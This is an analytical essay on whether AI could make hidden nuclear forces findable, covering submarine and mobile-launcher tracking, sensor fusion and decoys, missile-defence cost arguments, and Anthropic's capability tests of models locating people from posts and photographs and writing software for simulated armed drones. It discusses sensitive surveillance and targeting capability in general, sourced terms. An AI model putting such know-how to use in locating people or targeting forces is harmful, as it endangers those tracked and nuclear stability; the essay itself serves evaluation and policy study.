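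Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that scholars have badly underestimated American success at finding submarines and mobile missiles. The United States spent heavily on intelligence for this purpose during and after the Cold War, and they believe retaliatory forces were much more vulnerable than most analysts would admit. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised the research but expected critics to object to how often the argument relies on words such as "likely" and "could". Secret records might settle the matter. The public evidence supports the claim that American tracking was better than outsiders thought, but not the stronger claim that the United States could have destroyed every Soviet submarine.

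The advantage later shrank. The Soviet Navy began keeping its missile submarines in bastions, and Stefanick now considers Russia's missile submarines relatively difficult to track covertly. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send after them, about 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985. But the Soviet Union took years to adapt, and a state that is exposed for years may face several crises before it does.

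Long and Green's history is also a reason to be less confident in the recent studies. If most experts misjudged what the US Navy could do then, today's public assessments could be wrong in the same way. Sanchez and Stefanick can reason from physics and published research, but neither would reveal a secret programme.

### What a test could and could not pick up

A general-purpose model could affect some parts of the search much more than others. The table below applies the published arguments to each part.

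| Part of the search | Main limit | What a model could change directly |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting any trace of a submarine | Physics, quiet design, and the number and position of sensors | Almost nothing |
| Sending the data to analysts | Poor communication under water | Little |
| Telling a submarine from noise or a decoy | Faint signals, deception and a shortage of training data | Most, though the expected gain is small |
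| Keeping track of every submarine at once | Too few vessels and drones, and countermeasures | Some help with combining reports |

A dangerous-capability evaluation of ocean surveillance would therefore mostly concern the third row. A good score would show that a model can interpret the test recordings, but not that a navy has sensors in the right places or can hear a modern missile submarine at all. If the recordings were clearer than those a navy gets from such a submarine, the score would overstate the model's value, because published systems are less accurate on faint signals.

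Navies also mostly use specialised systems for this work. A frontier model might be mediocre at interpreting sonar and still help engineers build a specialised program that does it well. Pruet and colleagues observe that the line between specialised and general systems is blurring, so it would be worth continuing to test models even after a poor result today.

A bigger surprise would probably come from a new way of sensing. Despite his confidence, Stefanick urges the United States to keep studying ocean physics and testing new sensors in case some unexpected combination makes its submarines trackable. The first evidence of such a change would come from laboratories and sea trials, so a test of how well a model analyzes existing recordings would not detect it.

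## Mobile missile launchers and the combining of sensor data

A missile truck leaves far more evidence than a submarine on patrol, because cameras and radar work on land and the truck needs roads and places to park. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals probably already give the United States more information than its analysts can process, so AI could matter more here than at sea. He described the search as a problem of recognising patterns in a large dataset, which suits machine learning, and thought AI could greatly reduce the area that has to be searched. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the analyst's job to searching every book ever printed for Wally, who will have moved by the time anyone finds him.

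### The contest between hider and finder

The Soviet Union put its first road-mobile intercontinental missile into service in 1976. According to the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), the reasoning was that if the trucks scattered over a wide area, often under forest, an attacker would need far more warheads to be sure of destroying them. Even trucks that could be found were protected if the attacker was so unsure of their positions that an attack would require too many resources or probably fail. AI could weaken this protection merely by reducing that uncertainty.

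The best-known attempt to hunt mobile launchers, during the 1991 Gulf War, went badly. Pilots and special forces reported destroying more than 80 Iraqi launchers, which carried conventional missiles. Post-war investigations by the Pentagon and the United Nations confirmed almost none of these claims, according to LB.ua's *How to hunt missiles and the crews who launch them* (2026). Many of the reported launchers were decoys or ordinary lorries. Iraq still had at least ten launchers, and dozens of missiles ready to use.

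Sensors and software have improved enormously since 1991, so the failure that year is weak evidence of how many launchers a modern military would find. It is better evidence of how much confidence searchers can have in their results. The crews believed they were succeeding and learned otherwise only after the war. A state planning a disarming strike could not wait that long to learn whether its search had worked.

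### What sensor fusion can and cannot do

Sensor fusion combines data from cameras, radar, radio receivers and other instruments, much as a woman might combine clues to find a friend at a crowded festival. The friend texted twenty minutes ago that she was near the main stage, a photograph online shows her in a red coat, and someone thinks they heard her laughing by the food stalls. No single clue is enough, but together they suggest where to look first.

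The festival search can fail in several ways. The text may be out of date, a tent may block the view, and many other people own red coats. Two witnesses who saw the same stranger in a red coat add little more information than one. A friend who doesn't want to be found can also mislead the search by lending somebody her coat.

Published work makes large claims for combining sensor data. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) write in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that new technologies, including small satellites and machine learning, could together allow persistent surveillance and tracking of mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point on what superintelligent AI might do with better sensors predicts that the contest between hiding and finding will speed up but not end.

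Fetter and Sankaran are much more cautious about whether the combination would work against a capable opponent. Cloud and darkness leave gaps in camera coverage, and they conclude that camera satellites alone should not seriously threaten nuclear forces. Radar fills some of the gaps, but the opponent can disguise its launchers from radar too. Any estimate of a launcher's location also starts to go out of date as soon as the launcher moves.

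Ordinary vehicles so outnumber launchers that a program that mistook only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. Combining data from two sensors would help if their errors differed, but much less if the same decoy fooled both. In Ukraine, both armies have deployed decoys that imitate the appearance, heat and radar reflection of real equipment.

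Software can also overstate its own accuracy. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program that was trained on views of a single missile from a slanting angle and did well under those conditions. When testers gave it data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a 90 per cent success rate. Newer systems may cope better with a change of angle, but a commander would still need to know how far to trust their reported confidence in untested conditions.

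An opponent can create such conditions on purpose. Researchers have altered stop signs so that the software in automated cars misreads them, and alterations that fool one program often fool others. In 2020, researchers defeated 13 proposed defences against this kind of manipulation. No known attack or defence works in every case. Much of this research used image programs that are now old, so it is better evidence that deception is possible than of how often it would work today.

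A state at war can sometimes correct such mistakes during the fighting. In 1991 the American Patriot missile defence system struggled against Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight, and its software needed eleven modifications before it could handle them. An attacker attempting a disarming strike has no such opportunity. Peacetime practice won't fully solve the problem either, since the side hiding its launchers may keep its best countermeasures out of its exercises.

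### The debate over launcher survival

The modern argument starts with *The New Era of Counterforce*, which Lieber and Daryl Press published in 2017. They assume that arsenals have survived mainly through hardening and concealment, and they think technology has undercut both. They conclude that protecting an arsenal is far harder than it used to be and that disarming strikes have become possible. In their view, this also helps explain why nuclear-armed states have kept competing with each other, since a state has good reason to keep building and spying if its secure arsenal might not stay secure.

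Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that the article gave no valid technical basis for doubting American submarines, but their objection does not apply to its argument about truck-mounted launchers. That argument is weaker on how the launchers' owners would respond, because better sensors make launchers more vulnerable only if their owners fail to adapt quickly enough.

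The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held three workshops on AI and nuclear war in 2017. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports the discussions, which looked ahead to 2040 and concentrated on futures in which AI improves greatly but remains fallible and worse than people at some things. They excluded superintelligence because it would change the world beyond recognition. That choice was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now.

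At the second workshop, participants split into groups to discuss whether AI could track and target retaliatory forces. A group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI systems that generate realistic fakes, disagreed because they thought most machine learning is inherently open to manipulation, so states could use fakes to keep their launchers hidden. The workshop had only 19 participants, so it can't show what nuclear specialists or AI experts believe in general.

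Geist and Lohn concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) expressed more concern about the actual abilities. It argued that the hunt for mobile missiles was extending into the nuclear field and giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack deterrent forces.

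In a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Thomas MacDonald (2021) made the most direct case that launchers can survive. He modelled the use of radar satellites to track missile trucks and found that a capable system would cost a few hundred billion dollars and that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat it. He concluded that such satellites were unlikely to disrupt strategic stability.

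In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a talk at Stanford, MacDonald (2023) extended the analysis to several kinds of sensor working together. He argued that other scholars had greatly underestimated how hard mobile launchers are to track because they implicitly assumed that crews would operate them badly. In his view, simple changes in how crews operate can make launchers survivable today, and technical countermeasures could keep them survivable in the near future.

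If AI made satellites much cheaper, as Govind Pimpale expects, MacDonald's cost estimate would no longer hold. The argument about countermeasures might still hold, because a cheaper satellite is no better at distinguishing a launcher from a decoy. MacDonald's conclusion is more vulnerable if AI becomes good at seeing through countermeasures or if militaries don't use them well. The Soviet Navy took years to respond to American submarine tracking, and an army might be equally slow.

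Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND report, develops the point about fakes in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that AI helps the side that deceives as well as the side that searches. In a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) explains that Geist considers total awareness unattainable because of basic limits on reasoning under uncertainty. More data does not remove those limits when an opponent has planted some of it. Geist uses the term "fog-of-war machines" for deception systems that might combine AI-generated images, false signals and tricks against radar. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist thinks such deception could preserve nuclear deterrence.

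Countermeasures depend on the hider knowing roughly what it has to deceive. A state that doesn't know which sensors its rival has, or how the rival analyses the data, might spend heavily on decoys that don't work. But the finder may not know which countermeasures the hider is using, and it needs much more certainty. Lalwani pointed out that a state could be sure it had found every weapon only if it was also sure it had seen through every countermeasure.

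The public evidence favours MacDonald and Geist's view in the case of Russia and China, which have large territories and the means to build good decoys. Fetter and Sankaran reach a similar conclusion about technologically advanced and determined states, and add that Russia or China might help North Korea fool American software. Lieber and Press's warning is more convincing for a state that has few launchers and little room to hide them, or one that responds slowly. Secret capabilities could change any of these judgements.

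### Cheap ways to hide and what they cost

Many of the countermeasures analysts discuss publicly need no advanced technology. Lalwani mentioned covering roads with netting and building vehicles that look and behave like launchers. Winter-Levy added that faster trucks would make a first strike much harder. A country can take any of these measures without having AI as good as its rival's.

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a more thorough disguise, a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even with the sharpest satellite pictures, no one could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. A launcher like that would also be very hard to count under an arms control treaty, and in a war it would make every lorry a possible target.

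A less obvious risk of decoys is that they could lead both sides to build larger arsenals. If the decoys work, a rival that still wants the option of a first strike needs more warheads to cover the extra targets. The state using decoys may then respond by adding both launchers and decoys. Each side could see its own purchases as defensive.

Dispersal, or sending launchers out from their bases, brings the greatest risk of accidents. Having more trucks on the roads with live warheads creates more chances for a crash, a theft or a breakdown in communication. The change would be especially large for China if, as seems likely, it keeps most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. To be safer from a surprise attack, it would have to give up that separation, which makes accidental or unauthorised launch less likely.

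Dispersing launchers could also provoke the attack it is meant to guard against, if both sides already believed that war was close. Launchers are easiest to find at their bases. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a rival able to see preparations for dispersal may think it has a last chance to attack before the launchers leave, even if it could never follow them afterwards.

The most provocative response Lalwani discussed is attacking satellites to create gaps in surveillance during which launchers can move. She thought this was more likely in a conflict than in peacetime. Some satellites serve both conventional and nuclear missions, so their owner could mistake an attempt to protect launchers for the beginning of a nuclear attack.

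### Why the fear of being found matters

Geist and Lohn write that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A leader considering a disarming strike would want to be almost certain of finding everything, but a leader who fears such a strike may react to a modest chance that the rival can do it, because waiting for proof could mean losing the arsenal. An AI system could therefore be far too unreliable to justify an attack and still frighten the country it targets.

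Geist and Lohn add that a nearly effective capability might be even more dangerous than one that already works. One possible reason is that the threatened state has time to build new weapons, loosen control over launches or, in the worst case, attack while its forces can still survive. The owner might also overestimate a system that performs well in trials, as happened in the Air Force program.

Fear of a disarming strike has already led Russia to build an unusual weapon. In November 2015, Russian television showed plans for what is now known as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a very large nuclear warhead. Geist and Lohn interpret it as a response to American missile defences and America's ability to target Russian nuclear forces. It was enough for Russia to worry that a disarming strike might become possible during the decades its weapons would be in service, even if it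 did not believe one was possible at the time.

Ordinary military operations could produce the same fear in a crisis. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have strong reasons to hunt Chinese launchers that can fire either conventional or nuclear warheads, because they threaten its bases and ships. Fetter and Sankaran warn that Chinese leaders might see such attacks as the first stage of a disarming strike. AI that was good at finding these launchers would make that misunderstanding more likely, even if the country using it did not intend a disarming strike.

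Uncertainty can also make leaders more careful. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that widespread deception will encourage arms races and aggressive spying, but adds that doubt about the nuclear balance may reduce the temptation to strike first. States could both spend more in peacetime and hesitate more in a crisis. They would hesitate less if they thought the other side no longer shared their doubt.

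### Image-recognition systems and frontier models

Most of this debate concerns specialised software. An image classifier, for example, learns from labelled pictures to sort new ones into fixed categories, such as cars, trucks and boats. It can't explain an odd result or use a written report unless engineers add those abilities. A frontier model can discuss a picture, read documents in many languages and write programs, but it may be slower, costlier and less accurate than a classifier at sorting millions of similar images.

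The best-documented military examples use specialised AI. The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 to identify targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. In 2018 Reuters reported a secret American effort to train software to find signs of missile launch preparations in satellite images and other data, with North Korea among the countries of interest. These projects show that militaries wanted such tools well before today's frontier models existed, but not that the tools could find every launcher in a country trying to hide them.

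There is less evidence about general-purpose models. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran, but they do not say what kind of AI. Chinese researchers adapted Meta's Llama, a general-purpose model, into an intelligence tool, but Reuters did not report that they used it to look for nuclear forces. The main studies in the survivability debate did not test frontier models. Anthropic's test of whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, described in a later section, is closer to the subject.

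A frontier model would probably add most on analysts' less uniform tasks, such as reconciling reports that disagree, noticing when a source has become unreliable and deciding whether an unfamiliar object deserves a second look, rather than on sorting pictures. A model that did these tasks well could relieve the shortage of analysts even if it never outperformed a good classifier on a single image. Its errors might be harder to catch, because a fluent explanation can make a weak identification sound convincing.

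China shows many of its mobile missile launchers in parades through Beijing, and Winter-Levy thought pictures of them could help to train software. But a launcher on parade is clean, uncovered and meant to be seen. Recognising it there does not show that a model could recognise the same launcher under netting, or tell it from a decoy whose builders had studied the same photographs.

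## Models as military researchers: the indirect route

A frontier model could help a state find hidden nuclear forces in two ways. As an analyst, it would study the pictures, recordings and reports that the state already collects, so it would be limited to what the existing sensors record. As a researcher, it would help engineers develop better sensors, software and missile defences, and might make sensors cheap enough to buy in much larger numbers. It could do this research without seeing a picture of a missile truck.

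Govind Pimpale made the fullest case for the research route in June 2026. It is mainly an argument about money.

### Too expensive rather than impossible

Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do at the same time: stop the rival from launching on warning, find and destroy its submarines, find and destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance to use nuclear weapons. In Pimpale's view, deterrence has lasted because doing all this on the necessary scale costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. Specialists in submarine detection would dispute this claim about submarines.

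Missile defence reduces the number of hidden weapons an attacker has to find. Without it, the attacker must find every missile, but an attacker that could reliably stop 20 missiles could leave 20 unfound. Pimpale thinks a defence against an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal will probably remain implausible, but that a defence against a few dozen surviving missiles could become practical.

The economics depend on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's illustration, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If a rival spends $100 million on 100 more missiles, the defender must spend $1 billion to keep up. Suppose AI reduces the price of an interceptor to $100,000, while the rival, without equally good AI, still pays $1 million for a missile. The defender can then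 counter the same 100 missiles for $10 million.

But a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold drop, and Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold drop by the mid-2030s. The table below includes the tenfold case.

| Interceptor price | Cut in price | Cost of countering 100 missiles | Rival's cost of building them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | None | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $1 million | Tenfold | $100 million | $100 million |
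| $100,000 | Hundredfold | $10 million | $100 million |

A tenfold cut would only bring the two sides level. The defending side would fall behind again if it had to fire two interceptors at each missile, or if the rival added cheap decoys.

### Where the money goes

Even the tenfold cut requires that AI can do most of the intellectual work in aerospace engineering and that this work makes up most of the cost. The first claim is becoming easier to believe. Pimpale points out that OpenAI has made discoveries in mathematics and physics and that Anthropic is training its models in electrical engineering, though he considers AI much less mature in hardware than in software. His forecast does not depend on progress in robotics.

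For the second claim, Pimpale uses the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, including finance and legal work, another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent went on production, which covers materials, purchased parts, technicians and some engineers.

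These shares don't add up to a tenfold saving. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, the companies would still have to pay 31 to 51 per cent of their present costs, so the saving would be between twofold and a little over threefold. To reach tenfold, they would also have to cut production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Research and development also includes spending on fuel, test facilities and hardware, as well as intellectual work.

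Pimpale replies that the price of purchased parts also includes a lot of intellectual work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, a cost the manufacturer has to recover from a few sales. Pimpale expects AI to bring even larger savings on military equipment, because it requires more paperwork and staff with security clearances. But a state that ordered tens of thousands of satellites would get much of the saving on star trackers from the size of the order, with or without AI.

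AI would therefore save most on weapons that a state develops at great expense and buys in small numbers. *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reported a Pentagon estimate for the Next Generation Interceptor, a US system meant to stop a few missiles from North Korea or Iran. The estimate was $13.1 billion in up-front costs (including ten test interceptors), $2.3 billion for 21 operational interceptors, and $2.3 billion to run them. If AI cut the up-front costs tenfold and left the other costs unchanged, the programme would cost about a third as much, though each operational interceptor would still cost about $111 million.

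Interceptors in orbit are a very different case, because so many would have to be built that the cost of designing them matters much less than the cost of making them. They are central to Golden Dome, the Trump administration's plan for a national missile defence. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system broadly like the one the president had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with about 60 per cent of that spent on the orbital interceptors. According to the CBO details quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, the system would need 7,800 satellites at an average of $22 million each. Because each lasts only about five years, the United States would have to build roughly 30,000 of them. The 7,800 in orbit could engage just ten missiles at once, since most would be over the wrong part of the Earth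 at any given moment.

The launch cost of orbital defence has already fallen about as far as Pimpale expects the total cost to fall. Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome's need for more SBIs may moot savings* (2025) reported that launching a pound into orbit cost around $10,000 at the time of earlier government studies and about $1,200 by 2025. But the new plan covers larger threats and needs more interceptors, which may cancel out the saving. Launch now accounts for less than 5 per cent of CBO's estimate for the orbital interceptors, so cheaper launches would barely change the total. According to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026), the programme's leader has conceded that these interceptors may be too expensive to build.

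A tenfold cut in the cost of the whole system would still change what a superpower could afford. At CBO's prices, the first 7,800 satellites would cost about $172 billion, or $17 billion for each missile they could engage at once. The cut would reduce that to $1.7 billion per missile. If the number of satellites rises in proportion to the number of missiles, a defence against 30 surviving missiles would cost about $50 billion, plus about $10 billion a year for replacements. A rich country could pay that, which supports Pimpale's claim about budgets but not the claim about the cost-exchange ratio, because a rival would spend far less than $1.7 billion on another missile.

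The system would also have to work. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) concludes that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures, and that the United States would be paying for an "expensive yet brittle defense".

### Building takes time, and rivals can watch

Pimpale acknowledges limits other than money. In the longer version of his argument, he accepts that however capable AI becomes, research will eventually go no faster than people can run experiments. Mass production also depends on skills that factory workers have never written down, and he counts this among the largest uncertainties in his case. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, physical laboratories, production lines and test ranges will become the scarce resources once intelligence is plentiful.

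Armed forces are also slow to adopt AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks, including bureaucracy, industrial problems, testing requirements and the difficulty of fitting new systems together. Its case study is autonomous drones, and a system meant to support a nuclear attack would surely need more testing than a drone.

Pimpale allows three to five years to build the missile defences and admits that a state could hardly disguise them. Rivals would therefore have time to respond. In the 1980s, Reagan's plan for a missile shield encouraged a Soviet nuclear build-up, according to the Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion*. The Soviet Union could add warheads and decoys more cheaply than the United States could add defences. CBO judges that Russia's or China's existing missiles could overwhelm the system it costed,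 and that either country might build more anyway.

Pimpale expects a build-up of this kind to protect the weaker state only for a while. He says past arms races ended when both sides found them too expensive, but AI might make weapons cheaper for only one side, which could then keep building. That side would also have little reason to sign a treaty limiting its advantage. The weaker state could instead try to slow its rival's AI progress by disrupting chip supplies or sabotaging the training of new models. Pimpale thinks this would work only if it started early, and that the most extreme version, attacking data centres, would probably start a war.

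This argument depends on one country keeping a lead in AI for years. Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months in 2026. With a gap that short, China would have equally good AI for most of a three-to-five-year construction programme, and its own costs would fall too. Pimpale expects the gap to grow as companies guard their secrets more closely and the leading country uses its AI to build better AI. That may happen, but neither country has a lead that long now.

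### Temporary periods of vulnerability

In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani were more confident than Pimpale that deterrence would survive, but they thought speed could be decisive. Winter-Levy compared how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage arrives first, the threatened state is vulnerable until it catches up. For example, if one country starts using a much better way of finding launchers in 2031 and its rival can't counter it until 2033, the rival is exposed for two years. Extremely rapid AI progress could cause such a gap, but so could ordinary progress combined with a slow bureaucracy.

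The threatened state can't adapt until it notices the danger, and Winter-Levy expected it to notice new hardware much sooner than it would notice better analysis of existing data.

Pimpale's cost argument largely omits research that produces software rather than hardware. If a frontier model helped a state's engineers write a much better program for interpreting existing satellite data, the state could start using it comparatively quickly, without building a factory or anything else that foreign satellites could photograph. This seems a more plausible cause of a sudden period of vulnerability than a giant construction project. It would threaten mobile launchers more than submarines, because existing sensors record much more about what happens on land.

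The attacker has to adapt as well. Winter-Levy noted that even after an overnight breakthrough, a government would have to test the new system, change its military plans and convince its leaders, without any way to rehearse a disarming strike on the real targets. Lalwani doubted that a president would simply believe an AI system that gave the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. A two-year lead could easily run out before anyone trusted the system enough to act on it.

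Strategists also disagree about whether an incomplete advantage is worth having. In the main academic view, as Winter-Levy described it, destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little because the remaining 10 per cent would still be devastating. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US government policy, see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They would value better detection and cheaper interceptors long before either was good enough for a disarming strike. A government could therefore pay for both without planning such a strike, and its rivals could not easily tell whether it was planning one.

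### Deterrence and artificial general intelligence

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider a much more powerful AI researcher: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A country with AGI could put the equivalent of millions of brilliant scientists to work on weapons. Goldstein and Salib argue that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than which country gets it first. The first country to get AGI can't dictate terms to nuclear-armed rivals as long as deterrence holds, although it may win more proxy wars. If deterrence fails, the world becomes much more dangerous regardless of who gets AGI first.

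Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has predicted that superintelligent AI would locate nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib reply that arsenals may be hard to defeat because they are simple. A nuclear bomb needs no computer, and nobody can directly hack a weapon that isn't connected to a network, though the systems that carry launch orders may be more exposed. Goldstein and Salib don't claim to know which outcome will happen. They think the most common mistake is underestimating AI, and the second most common is imagining an AI that finds nothing difficult.

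Their account of how a threatened state might respond is a serious problem for Pimpale's argument. The state could let more people order a launch, set up a system that launches automatically, or threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could prevent. These measures would cost far less than a shield in orbit, so the leading country could outspend its rival and still not be safe. They would also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Pimpale agrees that last-resort threats might deter an attacker, but expects them to meet strong opposition at home and abroad.

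### Testing for research ability

For the research route, tests of general research and engineering ability would probably give earlier warning than tests of any military task. A model has to be able to do the research before anyone can use the results, and new hardware would then take years to build. Companies could also run the general tests without secret military data. For the analyst route, tests of military tasks may give earlier warning than general ones.

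Developers already test how well models can do AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, examines this subject. But those tests are an imperfect guide to how well models can do military engineering. An AI researcher can run most experiments on a computer, while an aerospace engineer needs test stands, materials and a factory, so a model could automate much of AI research without much effect on the price of a satellite.

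A closer test of Pimpale's claim would assign the same harmless hardware project to two teams of engineers, only one of which could use a frontier model, and compare the time and money each team spent. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests that include weapons engineering, but it describes no comparison of development costs.

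A high score on a general research test would not show which military technology would improve first, or whether hardware would get much cheaper. Governments could look for evidence of falling costs in the civilian space industry. If AI is going to make military hardware ten times cheaper, companies such as Rocket Lab should be able to develop rockets and satellites for much less money. Their published accounts would probably show the savings years before any state finished building what Pimpale describes.

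## What has been measured so far

No developer or research institute appears to have published an evaluation of a frontier model on ocean surveillance, combining data from military sensors, or locating mobile nuclear missiles. The closest public precedent for testing whether AI can find hidden nuclear forces is a set of tests on finding people, which Anthropic published on 10 September 2026 together with tests of whether models can write software for armed drones.

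Most of the results cover five models. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from Anthropic's most capable line at the time, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 came from its less capable lines. Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it privately.

### Finding people from what they post

Anthropic starts by observing that the cost of spying often protects people more than secrecy does. Much of the data that could expose them is already online or for sale, but few analysts can search it and connect the pieces. Sam Winter-Levy made a similar argument about searching for missile trucks.

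In one test, the models had to work out which accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook belonged to the same person, then sort the people into categories such as target, close associate of a target or bystander. Anthropic used 200 cases (68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard) set among protest movements in fictional versions of Mexico City and Kolkata. An AI model wrote all the posts.

Anthropic scored both tasks with a measure called F1, which penalises false links as well as missed ones. Suppose a case contains ten true links between accounts, and a model reports eight links, of which six are correct. Then 75 per cent of its reports are correct and it has found 60 per cent of the true links, which gives an F1 score of about 0.67 out of 1. A model can't score well by linking every account to every other, or by reporting only the most obvious link.

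Mythos Preview was best at linking accounts at all three levels of difficulty. Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading models on the easy and medium cases but fell behind on the hard ones, where the evidence was noisier and the people took more care to hide. The models differed less at sorting people into categories. Mythos Preview again came first and Sonnet 5 last, while Kimi K3 did about as well as Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

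Because the invented posts were repetitive and sometimes unnatural, Anthropic treats these scores as a rough comparison between models, not as a measure of how well the models would assess real people. The timing is more informative. An analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read a typical case of about 37,000 words, while Mythos Preview delivered a complete assessment in about 11 minutes. The 11 minutes exclude the time an agency would spend checking the answer, but the speed suggests that a shortage of analysts could ease quickly wherever the evidence is text.

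Anthropic also gave the models 6,000 photographs from Flickr and asked where each was taken. The models had no search tools and could not see the recorded locations. The main measure was median error, which was 37 km for Mythos Preview, meaning that half of its guesses were closer than that. It placed almost a quarter of the photographs within 1 km. Results were similar on a second set of photographs dating from after the models' training data ended, so the models were probably not just reproducing locations from their training data.

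For a human comparison, Anthropic used published results from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess a location from street-level pictures. Players in the top division, the best 0.01 per cent, had a median error of 151 km, compared with 1,714 km in the much weaker Gold division. Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability with outdoor photographs. The comparison is only suggestive. The players could look around and move within each scene, which should have helped them, but Flickr photographs may show famous places more often than random stretches of road do.

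Another test used tweets from 2010. The models read one week of posts from each of 1,697 people and estimated where each person lived, with the help of a restricted search tool. Every model had a median error of about 31 km or less, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York City. To check whether the models had memorised the dataset, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users, and no model did better than guessing New York.

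At least one model reliably located 135 of the 1,697 people to within 1 km of their homes. Of those, 95 had given their location away in their posts, for instance by naming a street or a university building, and Anthropic attributed another 23 mostly to luck. People trying to hide would make fewer such mistakes. But Anthropic restricted the searches to protect users' privacy, and it expects the models would do better without those limits.

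The table below compares the five models on the tasks for which Anthropic gave exact figures. The last column comes from one of the drone tests.

| Model | Median error, photographs | Photographs placed within 1 km | Median error, tweets | Simulated drone launches that hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km | 10% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km | 20% |
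| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km | 1.6% |

The gap between the best model and an open-weight one depends heavily on the task. Kimi K3's median error was about ten times Mythos Preview's on photographs, but only about a third larger on tweets. The gap also depends on the measure. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same median error on photographs, yet Kimi K3 placed far more of them within 1 km of the true location. The number placed within 1 km would matter more to anyone who needed an exact location.

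The models' ranking also changes between tasks. Opus 5 was much worse than either Mythos model at identifying where photographs were taken, but better than both at writing drone software. A developer therefore could not safely infer a model's ability to find missile launchers from its general capability or its score on a different military task.

### Software for armed drones

In the weapons tests, the models wrote software for a small simulated drone, then tested and revised it over a fixed number of flights. In the main test, the drone had to hit a vehicle on a road. Each model made 540 launches across nine levels of difficulty, and Opus 5 hit the vehicle in 20 per cent of them.

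That average combines hit rates that fell steeply as the task got harder. Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 per cent of launches and one moving at road speed on 47 per cent. When the vehicle's colour blended into its surroundings, Opus 5 hit it on 8 per cent of launches and the other models never did. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys.

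Crews of mobile missile launchers also rely on camouflage and decoys, but this result is only weak evidence that these would protect them. Anthropic points out that hiding a vehicle is easier in its simulation than in reality, because the graphics were simple and some drones in use have better cameras than the simulated one. In a separate test, where the drone dropped a weight on its target, camouflage gave much less protection. Mythos Preview landed the weight within five metres of a camouflaged car that zigzagged among obstacles on 53 per cent of flights, and Opus 5 did so on 44 per cent.

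The main test also began with the vehicle a few hundred metres away and already pointed out to the software. It measured the ability to hit a known target, but the difficult part of a disarming strike is finding the target in a large country.

The dropping test gave the clearest sign that open-weight models are catching up. Kimi K3 succeeded on 83 per cent of flights against a stationary target. Against a slowly moving target, it succeeded on 53 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for Opus 5. In the hardest setting, with gusting wind, Kimi K3 almost never succeeded, while Opus 5 succeeded on 28 per cent of flights.

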